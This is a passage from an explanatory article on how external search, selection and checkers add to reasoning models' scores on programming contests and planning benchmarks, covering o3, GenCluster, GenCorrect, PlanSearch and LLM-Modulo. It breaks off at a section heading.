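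The best evidence for this is the way o3 checked its own work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second one that used brute force, trying every possibility, and compared their outputs. In the example OpenAI published, o3 ran both programs on random strings of up to four letters and looked for mismatches. This improves on o1-ioi's 256 inputs in one respect, because a correct brute-force program supplies the right answers. o3 could also fix a mistake as soon as it found one, whereas the external script could only move on to another candidate. But brute force is practical only for small inputs, so the comparison can't show whether a program is too slow for large ones.

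Training also improved o3 on programming tasks for which OpenAI built no special selection layer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1.

The olympiad result is weaker evidence, because o3 still had an external layer. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most test-time compute. This rule is much simpler than o1-ioi's, but it still selects from a large pool of samples. o3 had also received more training and fresher data. The old pipeline added 57 points to o1-ioi's score. If training had made the pipeline unnecessary, it would add almost nothing to o3's score, but OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the pipeline or with 50 random submissions.

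o3's Codeforces rating also relied on selection. An appendix to OpenAI's paper explains that a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 programs per problem, and lists the results for all 102 problems. Adding up the listed probabilities, ten randomly chosen programs per problem would have solved about 62 problems on average. With the ranking, o3 solved 73, and 79 had at least one correct program in the pool. The scorer therefore recovered about 65% of the distance between random choice and full coverage. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, which gives ten random submissions a 5% chance of including one, yet the first program submitted was correct.

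So o3's training replaced the handwritten rules more clearly than it replaced sampling and ranking. OpenAI's entries in later contests followed the same pattern. At the 2025 olympiad, its system scored 533.29 and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI used several general-purpose models with no olympiad training, then used another model and a simple heuristic to choose what to submit. OpenAI's Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model itself might do better than any such selection step.

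A month later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who said that the company had used "no bespoke test-time harness". But GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. This is still external search, with a model doing the selection that a hand-written script used to do. Rohaninejad didn't say how many candidates the models produced, so it is unclear how difficult the selection was.

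By mid-2026 an OpenAI agent could solve all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The score alone doesn't show whether Brown's prediction is right, because testing it requires comparing the same model with and without an external layer.

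### GenCluster's tournament

Researchers at Nvidia have made such comparisons with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a system called GenCluster and tested it with OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 olympiad problems.

GenCluster closely follows o1-ioi's pipeline up to the clustering step. For each of the 39 subtasks, it samples 5,000 programs, collects 100 validated test inputs, and groups programs with identical outputs. It then ranks the clusters in a tournament, with each cluster represented by its program with the longest chain of thought. In each match, the model reads two programs and picks the better one, and every cluster plays ten matches against random opponents. GenCluster submits programs from the clusters with the most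 wins, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest.

Samadi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing among the programs gpt-oss-120b wrote. The limit of 50 submissions per problem applies to every row of the table except the last.

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
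| Tournament between random members of each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament between the longest-chain members (GenCluster) | 446.75 |
| No limit on submissions | 499.51 |

GenCluster scored almost 147 points more than random choice and passed the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Running the programs and choosing from the largest clusters was no better than choosing at random, presumably because correct programs were rare on the hard subtasks and the most common behavior was wrong. Most of the gain came from having the model compare programs after clustering had removed duplicates.

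o3's selection rule did worse than random here. Samadi and colleagues still found chain length useful within a cluster, where entering the longest-chain program instead of a random one added 40 points. The difference might come from long chains in which the model never found a solution. For its own run on the 2025 olympiad, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek also submitted the 50 programs with the longest chains, but first discarded programs that failed the sample tests and responses in which the model said it couldn't solve the problem. Without a random baseline for o3, there is no way to know whether OpenAI's rule helped its score or lowered it.

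The same calculation as for o1-ioi gives the share of the possible gain that each selection method recovered. The o3 row is in numbers of Codeforces problems, and the other rows are in olympiad points.

| System | Random choice | With selection | Relaxed limit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 2024 olympiad | 156 | 213 | 362.14 | 28% |
| o3, Codeforces | 62 | 73 | 79 | 65% |
| GenCluster, 2025 olympiad | 300.10 | 446.75 | 499.51 | 74% |

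The percentages show that selection still helped reasoning models newer than o1, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the contests and models differ.

GenCluster's score also rose with the size of the pool. It scored 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask, and a hundredfold increase added 114 points, or about 57 for each tenfold increase. The gap between its score and the score it would get with unlimited submissions widened as the pool grew, because the good programs became harder to find. The tournament ranked the best program's cluster first on 17 of the 39 subtasks and in the top ten on 28. If the script divided its submissions evenly, it would have only about eight per subtask.

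More test inputs don't fully solve this problem. Samadi and colleagues found that extra inputs separated good programs from bad ones more reliably, but also split the pool into more clusters for the tournament to rank. Running more matches didn't help much either, as the score levelled off at about ten matches per cluster. They suggest that the model's limits as a judge may be the cause.

### GenCorrect's rounds of feedback

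The selection systems of o1-ioi and GenCluster generate all their programs before submitting any, whereas a human contestant would look at the score of one attempt before writing the next. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) let models do the same with GenCorrect, a five-round method.

In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The script discards broken ones and picks ten whose code differs as much as possible. It submits these ten and records the best score so far on each subtask. In the next round, the model receives those scores along with a few of the earlier programs, and must choose one unsolved subtask to work on. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the olympiad's limit of 50 per problem. The system generates at most 6,000 programs for all six problems, compared with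 195,000 for GenCluster.

Ficek and colleagues used two Nvidia models, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC with 550 billion. They trained both on solutions written by a DeepSeek model, and also trained Nano-CC with some reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' average scores on the 2025 olympiad.

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem, before the extra training | 130 | 273 |
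| One program per problem, after it | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, first round (10 submissions) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds (50 submissions) | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 programs per problem, all submitted | 461 | 505 |

A better model doesn't necessarily gain less from an external layer. Ultra-CC scored higher than the trained Nano-CC with a single program, and the layer still added more to its score, 198 points compared with 177. Training didn't reduce the value of sampling for Nano-CC, either. Submitting 200 programs instead of one added 142 points before training and 170 after.

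The contribution of the feedback is harder to measure. Some of the gain over a single program comes from having 50 chances instead of one. Nano-CC gained another 108 points after the first round and Ultra-CC gained 158, but the later rounds added 800 programs and 40 submissions per problem as well as feedback. Ficek and colleagues didn't report a control with the same number of programs and submissions but no feedback.

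In the closest comparison, submitting 200 independent programs scored about the same as five rounds of GenCorrect. GenCorrect's main advantage here is that it needs only a quarter as many submissions, which matters when an outside judge limits them. A developer with a good test suite can run all 200 programs through it, and may have less reason to use GenCorrect, which is more complicated.

Feedback also seems to help more when it is detailed. At the ICPC, a program either solves the whole problem or earns nothing. On the 12 problems of the 2025 final, GenCorrect raised the average number solved from 8.6 after the first round to 9.4 for Nano-CC, and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC, which did not improve after the second round. Ficek and colleagues think these all-or-nothing verdicts gave the models too little information, compared with the olympiad's subtask scores.

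An earlier Nvidia model had reached gold-medal level with a similar loop. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on the 2025 olympiad. The model wrote 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds on each subtask, and received the judge's verdicts between rounds. In Ficek and colleagues' tests, the same model averaged about 223 points with one program per problem.

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a specialized version of Ultra-CC during the olympiad in Tashkent, under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. Xu Qiwen of China had the best human score, 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had outscored the best human on an olympiad's problems. The run was unofficial, the organizers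 did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 chips at once.

To prepare for it, they stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which let it write 3.7 times as many tokens per second but cut its one-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, a loss of about 40 points. They used some of that speed for a final round of 1,000 programs per problem, and chose among these by running them on generated inputs, much as o1-ioi had done. After the contest, they ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems, and it averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, so the special preparations may have added little to the standard rounds of feedback.

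## Searching over plans: PlanSearch with and without o1-mini

o1-ioi and GenCluster drew thousands of programs from the same prompt and then tried to find the good ones. But if a model keeps returning to the same wrong idea, most of its programs will be variations on that idea, and no selection rule can help. PlanSearch tries to make the programs differ in their underlying idea. The model first writes many plans for a problem in ordinary language, and only then turns each plan into a program.

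In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Scale AI, tested PlanSearch on four ordinary models and on o1-mini. PlanSearch solved far more problems than repeated sampling on the ordinary models but made almost no difference on o1-mini. The paper is an early direct test of stacking external search on a model that already reasons at inference. Its main scores measure coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

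### Evidence that the idea matters

Wang and colleagues first tested whether a model can write a correct program once it has the right idea. They had GPT-4o attempt each problem from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, 1,000 times, and dropped the problems it never solved. A model then described a working program in plain language, at various lengths. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, used the problem and the description to write its own program. Even a description of about ten tokens, roughly the length of "sort by end time, then choose greedily", clearly raised its success rate, and longer descriptions raised it further. The short descriptions are better evidence because a long one can give away much of the code.

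In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches of its own for each problem, and then 25 programs from each sketch. Wang and colleagues kept the 75 problems that the model solved sometimes but not always, which left 375 sketches. The success rates for individual sketches clustered near 0% and 100% much more than those for whole problems did.

This affects how best to divide a fixed number of attempts among sketches. Suppose two in five sketches for a problem always lead to working programs and the rest never do. Ten programs written from a single sketch have a 40% chance of including a working one. Ten programs written from ten different sketches have a chance of 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99%.

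Nobody checked whether the sketches were correct, so some of those near 0% may have contained a good idea that GPT-4o-mini couldn't implement. Either way, generating more programs from such a sketch would be a waste.

IdeaSearch, which Wang and colleagues tested alongside PlanSearch, is the simplest way to use this finding. The model writes a sketch in one call, then writes the program in a separate call, given the problem and the sketch. It writes a new sketch for every program. IdeaSearch did somewhat better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning and program in one response.

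### From observations to programs

PlanSearch adds a stage before the sketch, in which the model collects and combines observations about the problem:

1. The script asks the model for useful observations about the problem, and typically gets three to six.
2. It forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty set.
3. For each subset, it shows the model the problem and those observations and asks for new observations that build on them. It then forms all subsets of at most two of the new observations.
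4. For each of these second-layer subsets, the model writes a solution sketch. The script then tells the model that the sketch is wrong and asks for a criticism and an alternative.
5. The model turns each sketch into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

An example in the 2025 conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper starts with observations such as "Use hashmaps" and "Use binary search", then combines them into more specific ones, such as precomputing positions for each subsequence.

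With n observations, the number of subsets is

1 + n + C(n, 2)

so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 branches. If each branch produces four new observations, the second layer has 11 × 11 = 121 branches, and two sketches for each make 242 programs. Five observations at each stage would give 512. In practice PlanSearch usually wrote 300 to 400 programs per problem. If every step takes one call, the version with 242 programs needs about 740 calls to the model.

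PlanSearch doesn't check the observations, and Wang and colleagues expected many of them to be wrong. The observations are meant to push the model toward ideas it wouldn't otherwise try. For the same reason, the script labels every first sketch wrong, even if it is right. PlanSearch also doesn't score its branches or drop the bad ones, so the tree grows quickly. Wang and colleagues stopped at two layers to limit the computation.

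In tests of variations of the procedure with GPT-4o-mini, the maximum subset size hardly mattered. More layers of observations helped when the model had more than about 50 attempts. The steps that turn observations into code added only small gains.

### Results on ordinary models and o1-mini

The LiveCodeBench problems in this test came out between May and September 2024. Wang and colleagues chose those dates because the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their best-performing ordinary model with PlanSearch, ended in April. The last three columns of the table are based on 200 programs per problem.

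| Model | pass@1 | Repeated sampling | IdeaSearch | PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues compare Sonnet's 77.0% with the best scores among the four ordinary models, which were DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 41.4% for a single attempt and GPT-4o's 60.6% for repeated sampling. Sonnet scored 40.3% for a single attempt and 55.6% for repeated sampling.

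The four ordinary models were within 2.4 points of each other with one attempt but up to 12.1 points apart with PlanSearch, so single-attempt scores poorly predicted how much a model would gain from search. IdeaSearch alone accounted for half to four-fifths of PlanSearch's gain over repeated sampling on these models. The observation tree added another 3 to 7 points.

One can measure PlanSearch's advantage over repeated sampling in percentage points, or as a share of the problems that repeated sampling left unsolved:

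share of failures removed = (PlanSearch − repeated sampling) / (100 − repeated sampling)

For Sonnet, this is 21.4 / 44.4, or 48%.

| Model | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.6 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 17.1 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.4 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 0.5 | 5% |

Measuring the share of failures removed accounts for o1-mini having only 9.2 points left to gain. If PlanSearch had removed 48% of its failures, as it did for Sonnet, o1-mini would have gained 4.4 points and reached 95.2%. The 9.2-point limit explains why o1-mini couldn't gain 21 points, but it doesn't fully explain why it gained only half a point.

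But the measure counts all failures equally, though some problems were almost certainly harder than others. o1-mini solved more problems with one attempt than Sonnet did with 200, so Sonnet's failures must have included many problems that o1-mini could solve on its first try. The problems that o1-mini failed 200 times were probably much harder. The 5% is also a very rough estimate. Wang and colleagues put the number of problems in their benchmarks in the low hundreds, so half a percentage point is about one problem.

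### Two explanations for the small gain

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why PlanSearch added so little to o1-mini. Naively stacking one search method on another may bring diminishing returns, and LiveCodeBench scores were already so high that there was little room for improvement. They think a larger difference might appear with more than 200 attempts, but they couldn't afford to test this.

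Later results in *StoryCoder* (2026) give some support to the saturation explanation. The paper tests a method that rewrites a programming problem as a narrative before the model solves it. The method's advantage over repeated sampling shrank with more attempts on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, but kept growing on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

However, a high starting score didn't always prevent a large gain in Wang and colleagues' tests. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 91.4% of the problems with 200 ordinary samples, slightly more than o1-mini's 90.8% on LiveCodeBench. PlanSearch raised this to 99.3%, reducing the number of unsolved problems from about 14 of 164 to about one. A model may fail a short task because it misreads an instruction or misses a special case, and a new plan could easily fix that.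 The problems o1-mini didn't solve may have required an idea it didn't have. So the saturation explanation depends on which problems remain unsolved, which the overall score doesn't show.

The stacking explanation is also plausible, since PlanSearch may have repeated work that o1-mini already did in its chain of thought. o1-mini may also have ignored the observations in the prompt and solved the problem as usual. If so, PlanSearch would have been a form of repeated sampling that used extra compute. The results can't distinguish stacking from saturation, because Wang and colleagues ran o1-mini only on LiveCodeBench.

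The o1-mini version of PlanSearch also omitted the pseudocode step and reworded some prompts, because OpenAI's API had refused many of the originals. Omitting the step probably didn't matter much, since it had added little for GPT-4o-mini.

With only a few attempts, PlanSearch did worse than repeated sampling on o1-mini.

### Measuring the diversity of ideas

Wang and colleagues also found that o1-mini's ideas were not very diverse. To measure this, they took up to 40 programs for each problem, had a model describe each one in plain language, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether each pair used the same idea. The diversity score is

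D = 1 − (number of similar pairs) / C(n, 2)

where n is the number of programs. If three of four programs share an idea and the fourth uses another, three of the six pairs are similar and D is 0.5. D is 0 if all the programs share an idea and 1 if no two do. It is therefore the chance that two randomly chosen programs differ in their idea. (The paper at one point gives the reverse definition by mistake.)

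The score depends on both the number of ideas and how evenly the programs are spread across them. With 40 programs and two ideas, D is 0.51 if 20 programs use each idea, but 0.05 if 39 use one and a single program uses the other.

Across the models and search methods, higher diversity scores went with larger relative improvements from one attempt to 200. o1-mini fitted this pattern, with low diversity and a small improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that diversity can predict how much a model will gain from search.

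It is less clear that o1-mini's low diversity caused its small gain. A model that solves a problem nearly every time will often use the same correct idea, so its diversity score will be low because it is good at the problem. A strong model also has less room for relative improvement. o1-mini started at 69.5% and could improve by at most 44% of that score, while a model starting at 40% could improve by 150%. Both effects would produce some of the correlation between diversity and gains even if diversity had no influence on the gains. A better test would measure diversity only on problems the model usually fails.

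Training can still reduce useful variety. Wang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. On LiveCodeBench, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did much worse with one attempt but overtook the instruction-trained version as the number of attempts grew. They suspect that this training concentrates a model on a single good response. They didn't see this reversal for the Llama models on the same benchmark, and they didn't include reasoning models in the comparison.

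### The cost in tokens and first attempts

PlanSearch generated an average of 1,428 tokens per program on the ordinary models, compared with 244 for repeated sampling. The main results compare the methods at 200 programs each, which favors PlanSearch because it uses more tokens. At these rates, 200 PlanSearch programs take about 286,000 tokens, enough for about 1,170 programs from repeated sampling.

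Wang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of generated tokens. PlanSearch pulled ahead at about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for 7 PlanSearch programs or 41 ordinary samples. These figures exclude the tokens in the prompts, which contain the problem and the earlier observations. They also don't apply to o1-mini, which would write hidden reasoning at every step of the procedure.

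PlanSearch also lowered pass@1 for several models, most notably Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a script forces a model to try many ideas, it tries its best idea less often. Wang and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with two imaginary models and three problems. The first model solves the problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the second with 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 attempts, the first solves 67% and the second solves 84%.

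Filtering programs by public tests, as o1-ioi did, can recover much of the loss. When Wang and colleagues submitted only programs that passed these tests, Sonnet with PlanSearch reached 77.1% with 20 submissions, compared with 77.0% with 200 unfiltered submissions. The filter also raised PlanSearch's pass@1 well above that of unfiltered repeated sampling. However, it reduces only the number of submissions, not the number of tokens used.

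### A fairer baseline for concept-guided sampling

Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar idea to mathematics in *GuidedSampling*. They had a model list concepts that might help with a problem, such as the names of theorems, and then write several solutions using each one. On one problem from MATH, 892 of 1,000 ordinary samples used the same inequality, which consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, 77 of 1,000 did. Handa and colleagues reported that the method raised pass@50 by an average of about 21.6% across several benchmarks.

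Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, found that most of this advantage came from a weak baseline. Handa and colleagues had run the baseline, repeated sampling, with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. Temperature determines how readily the model picks less probable tokens, and top-p restricts its choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. With top-p at 0.5, the model must choose a token whenever that token has a probability of at least 50%, so the baseline's samples had little chance to vary.

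Labiad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 500 MATH problems with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 to write the concepts and the same five to write the answers. GuidedSampling now did slightly worse than repeated sampling in 24 of the 25 combinations and 0.1 points better in the other. This was partly because the Qwen models wrote only one or two concepts per problem on average. But a Llama model that wrote more than three also did worse with GuidedSampling.

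This criticism doesn't apply directly to PlanSearch. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 before choosing 0.9 for the ordinary models, with a top-p of 0.95. Their repeated-sampling baseline could therefore produce varied samples, and PlanSearch still beat it by 12 to 21 points.

The new baseline also solved between 89% and 96% of the MATH problems, which left little room for improvement, so Labiad and colleagues retested each model on the problems it had failed in all 100 ordinary attempts. They also asked for up to ten concepts in a single response instead of one at a time. With these changes, concepts raised pass@50 in 22 of the 25 combinations, by up to 9.7 points. The one-at-a-time method also helped on these problems, but less.

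They explain this with a formula for k attempts divided equally among M concepts:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/M) × … × (1 − p_M)^(k/M)

where p₁ to p_M are the chances of success with each concept. For example, a user might give each of ten concepts two attempts. If one concept raises the chance of success to 30% and the other nine lead nowhere, coverage is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If an ordinary attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 20 ordinary attempts would give only 33%, so the concepts help. If an ordinary attempt succeeds 10% of the time, they would give 88%, and the concepts do harm because most of them waste attempts. The same effect could explain why PlanSearch did worse than repeated sampling on o1-mini with few attempts, since o1-mini could already solve most of the problems in one.

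Better concepts can make a large difference on hard problems. Labiad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write concepts for a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding the smaller model based on how often the larger one then succeeded. They tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems that the larger model had failed 128 times each.

| Hints given to the larger model | pass@128 |
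|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Ten generic hints | 22.6% |
| Trained model's concepts for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained model's concepts | 28.9% |
| Trained model's concepts | 39.2% |

The score without hints is above zero because all 128 earlier attempts at some problems had failed by bad luck, although each had a small chance of success. Concepts for the wrong problem helped only slightly more than generic hints, so most of the gain came from ideas that fitted the problem, not from varying the prompt. Spreading the attempts over several concepts also helped. The larger model solved 39.8% of the problems when it used ten of the trained model's concepts, but only 22.7% when all 128 attempts used the same one.

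Writing the concepts took less than a quarter of the computation needed for one answer, so this method adds almost no computation to 128 attempts. Training the smaller model took a lot of computation, however, because scoring each set of concepts required 128 answers from the larger one. Labiad and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models, so it is still unclear whether good concepts would help a model like o1-mini on the problems it can't solve.

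### Plans and diversity in current models

Writing a plan before the program doesn't reliably help today's stronger models. Wang, Sun and colleagues, a different team from the one behind PlanSearch, tested this on 175 LiveCodeBench problems in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). They turned off the models' reasoning modes where possible and gave each model one attempt per plan.

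| Model writing the program | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |

A model's own plan made little difference or lowered its score, while a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol helped the other three models a lot. Bad plans could also lower a strong model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 60.0% when it followed plans by DeepSeek-V4 Pro. These results agree with the early PlanSearch experiments, in which success depended mainly on whether the sketch was right. They don't test PlanSearch's main claim that many different plans are more likely to include a right one. But a user with access to a stronger model might do better asking it for one plan than asking a weaker model for hundreds.

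Current models still produce a narrow range of ideas under ordinary sampling. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared 50 programs per problem from each of 24 models with programs by human contestants on 1,000 contest problems. It scored each set of programs by estimating the number of distinct algorithms in it. The human programs scored 14.27, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. Combining the programs of all 24 models produced less variety than prompting one model well, because the models tended to favor the same popular approach. The best prompting strategy reached about 70% of the human score. This added variety may not lead to more solved problems, since a model can find several algorithms for a problem it would have solved anyway.

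## Adding outside checkers and tree search

PlanSearch varies what a model tries, but every observation and sketch in the search comes from the model. A checker outside the model can test an answer against the rules of the task and send back errors the model missed. A tree search can use the checker's results to decide which answer to work on next.

Planning problems are a good place to test outside checkers and tree search because a short program can check a plan exactly. It carries out the actions one at a time and tests whether each is legal and whether the plan reaches the goal.

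### o1-preview on PlanBench

PlanBench is a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the solutions take 2 to 16 steps.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini about a week after their release. Their tests included Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of Blocksworld's actions and relations with unrelated words. They also made a version with random strings as names, in case Mystery Blocksworld was in o1's training data.

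| Version | Best non-reasoning model | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 0% | – | 37.3% |

The underlying problems are the same in all three versions, so a model that relied only on the stated rules should do equally well on each. o1-preview did much better than earlier models on the disguised problems, but its drop from 97.8% to 37.3% suggests it still depended heavily on familiar wording.

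o1-preview also did poorly on problems that needed longer plans. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues then changed 100 of the small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview recognized this in 27% of cases. In 54% it wrote a full plan anyway, and in the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation. On the randomized version, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

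Running o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version. It took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more. Fast Downward's plans are also guaranteed to be correct. o1-preview got 13 of the 600 ordinary problems wrong, and its answers gave no reliable sign of which ones were wrong.

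Fast Downward needs a formal description of the problem, including every action, its conditions and its effects. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that a cheap language model can often translate a problem into that form. When it can, there is little reason to have a reasoning model search for the plan.

### o1 in a loop with a plan checker

For problems without a suitable planner, the same research group had developed LLM-Modulo, which combines a language model with a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer. The model proposes a plan, and the checker tests it. If the plan fails, a script sends the model the errors and prompts it for another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes or the budget runs out.

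In Blocksworld, for example, a model might propose picking up block A while block B is on top of it. The checker carries out the plan up to that step, finds that the action isn't allowed, and returns the error. The model can then move B first.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview in such a loop. The last column below gives the share of o1-preview's original failures that the loop removed.

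| Task | o1-preview alone | With the checker | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long problems | 23.65% | 98.2% | 98% |
| Graph coloring | 64% | 94% | 83% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 61% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 35% |
| Trip planning | 4% | 15.5% | 12% |

These gains are much larger than those o1-mini got from PlanSearch. On the long Blocksworld problems, the loop raised the total cost from $52 to $139 but lowered the cost per solved problem by about a third, because it solved many more of them.

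Some of the improvement comes from having more attempts, but a rough calculation suggests that this can't explain all of it on Blocksworld. If every call costs the same, $139 pays for about 2.7 attempts per problem. If the script had stopped at the first correct plan but given the model no feedback, the expected share of problems solved would be the number of attempts per problem times the success rate, or 2.7 × 23.65% ≈ 63%. Uneven difficulty would lower this figure, because most of the retries would go to problems the model rarely solves. The loop reached 98.2%, so the error messages probably helped a lot. The estimate would be too low if later calls were much cheaper than the first, since the same money would have bought more attempts.

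Because o1's chain of thought is hidden, outsiders can't see how the model used the messages. It may have repaired the faulty step or made a new plan that avoided it.

The loop guarantees that any plan it returns is correct, but not that it will find one, though the user knows which problems remain unsolved. The guarantee covers only the rules in the checker, so a travel plan can pass the check and still fail if those rules leave out a closed road. If no plan exists, the loop keeps rejecting proposals until the budget runs out, because failing to find a plan doesn't prove that there isn't one.

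A cheaper model can also work in a loop. GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.02 per 100 PlanBench problems, so one call to o1-preview cost as much as roughly 2,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini. In earlier tests that Valmeekam and colleagues cite, LLM-Modulo solved 82% of a subset of the small Blocksworld problems without a reasoning model. The group's journal paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025), includes a case study in which other ways of using test-time compute did as well as o1 at the same price, and reports that outside checks improved o1 further.

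### What a checker adds

Repeated sampling draws every attempt from the same distribution, p(y | x), where x is the question and y the answer. More samples show which answers the model gives most often, but not which answer is correct.

A checker changes what the next attempt is based on. The model now produces an answer from

p(y | x, y₁, f₁)

where y₁ is its first answer and f₁ is the feedback on it. The feedback depends on whether y₁ actually works, not on how likely the model was to write it.

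Detailed feedback can rule out many wrong answers at once. Suppose that 90% of a model's plans start by picking up a covered block, which is illegal, and that half of the rest work. Each independent attempt then has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 14%. If the checker reports only that a plan failed, the model has ruled out just that plan, but if it reports that the block is covered, the model can avoid every plan that starts with that move, and its next attempt has a 50% chance of success.

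Feedback only helps if the model uses it, and its quality matters. A model that reviews its own answer can use extra computation to find a mistake, but it gets no new outside evidence. Consistent with this, the AI Security Institute found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam helped much more when models learned whether each answer was right.

Some checkers supply facts that aren't in the prompt, such as whether a flight has seats left or how a program behaves on a particular server, and a model can't get those facts by reasoning longer. A Blocksworld checker only applies rules that are already in the prompt. It helps because it applies them without mistakes, so a model that became reliable at following the rules would need it less.

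Models have improved greatly at such planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight areas, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them without tools, with one response per problem. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of three conventional planners, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and GPT-5 solved 205. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152.

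Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a program called VAL, because even these models can return a plan that doesn't work. VAL gave the models no feedback, but a user could run both Gemini and Scorpion Maidu and keep any plan that VAL accepts. Gemini was far better at some kinds of problems and Scorpion Maidu at others. Running both would have solved at least 279 problems, the total from taking the better of their two scores on each kind of problem.

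### Microsoft's study of nine models

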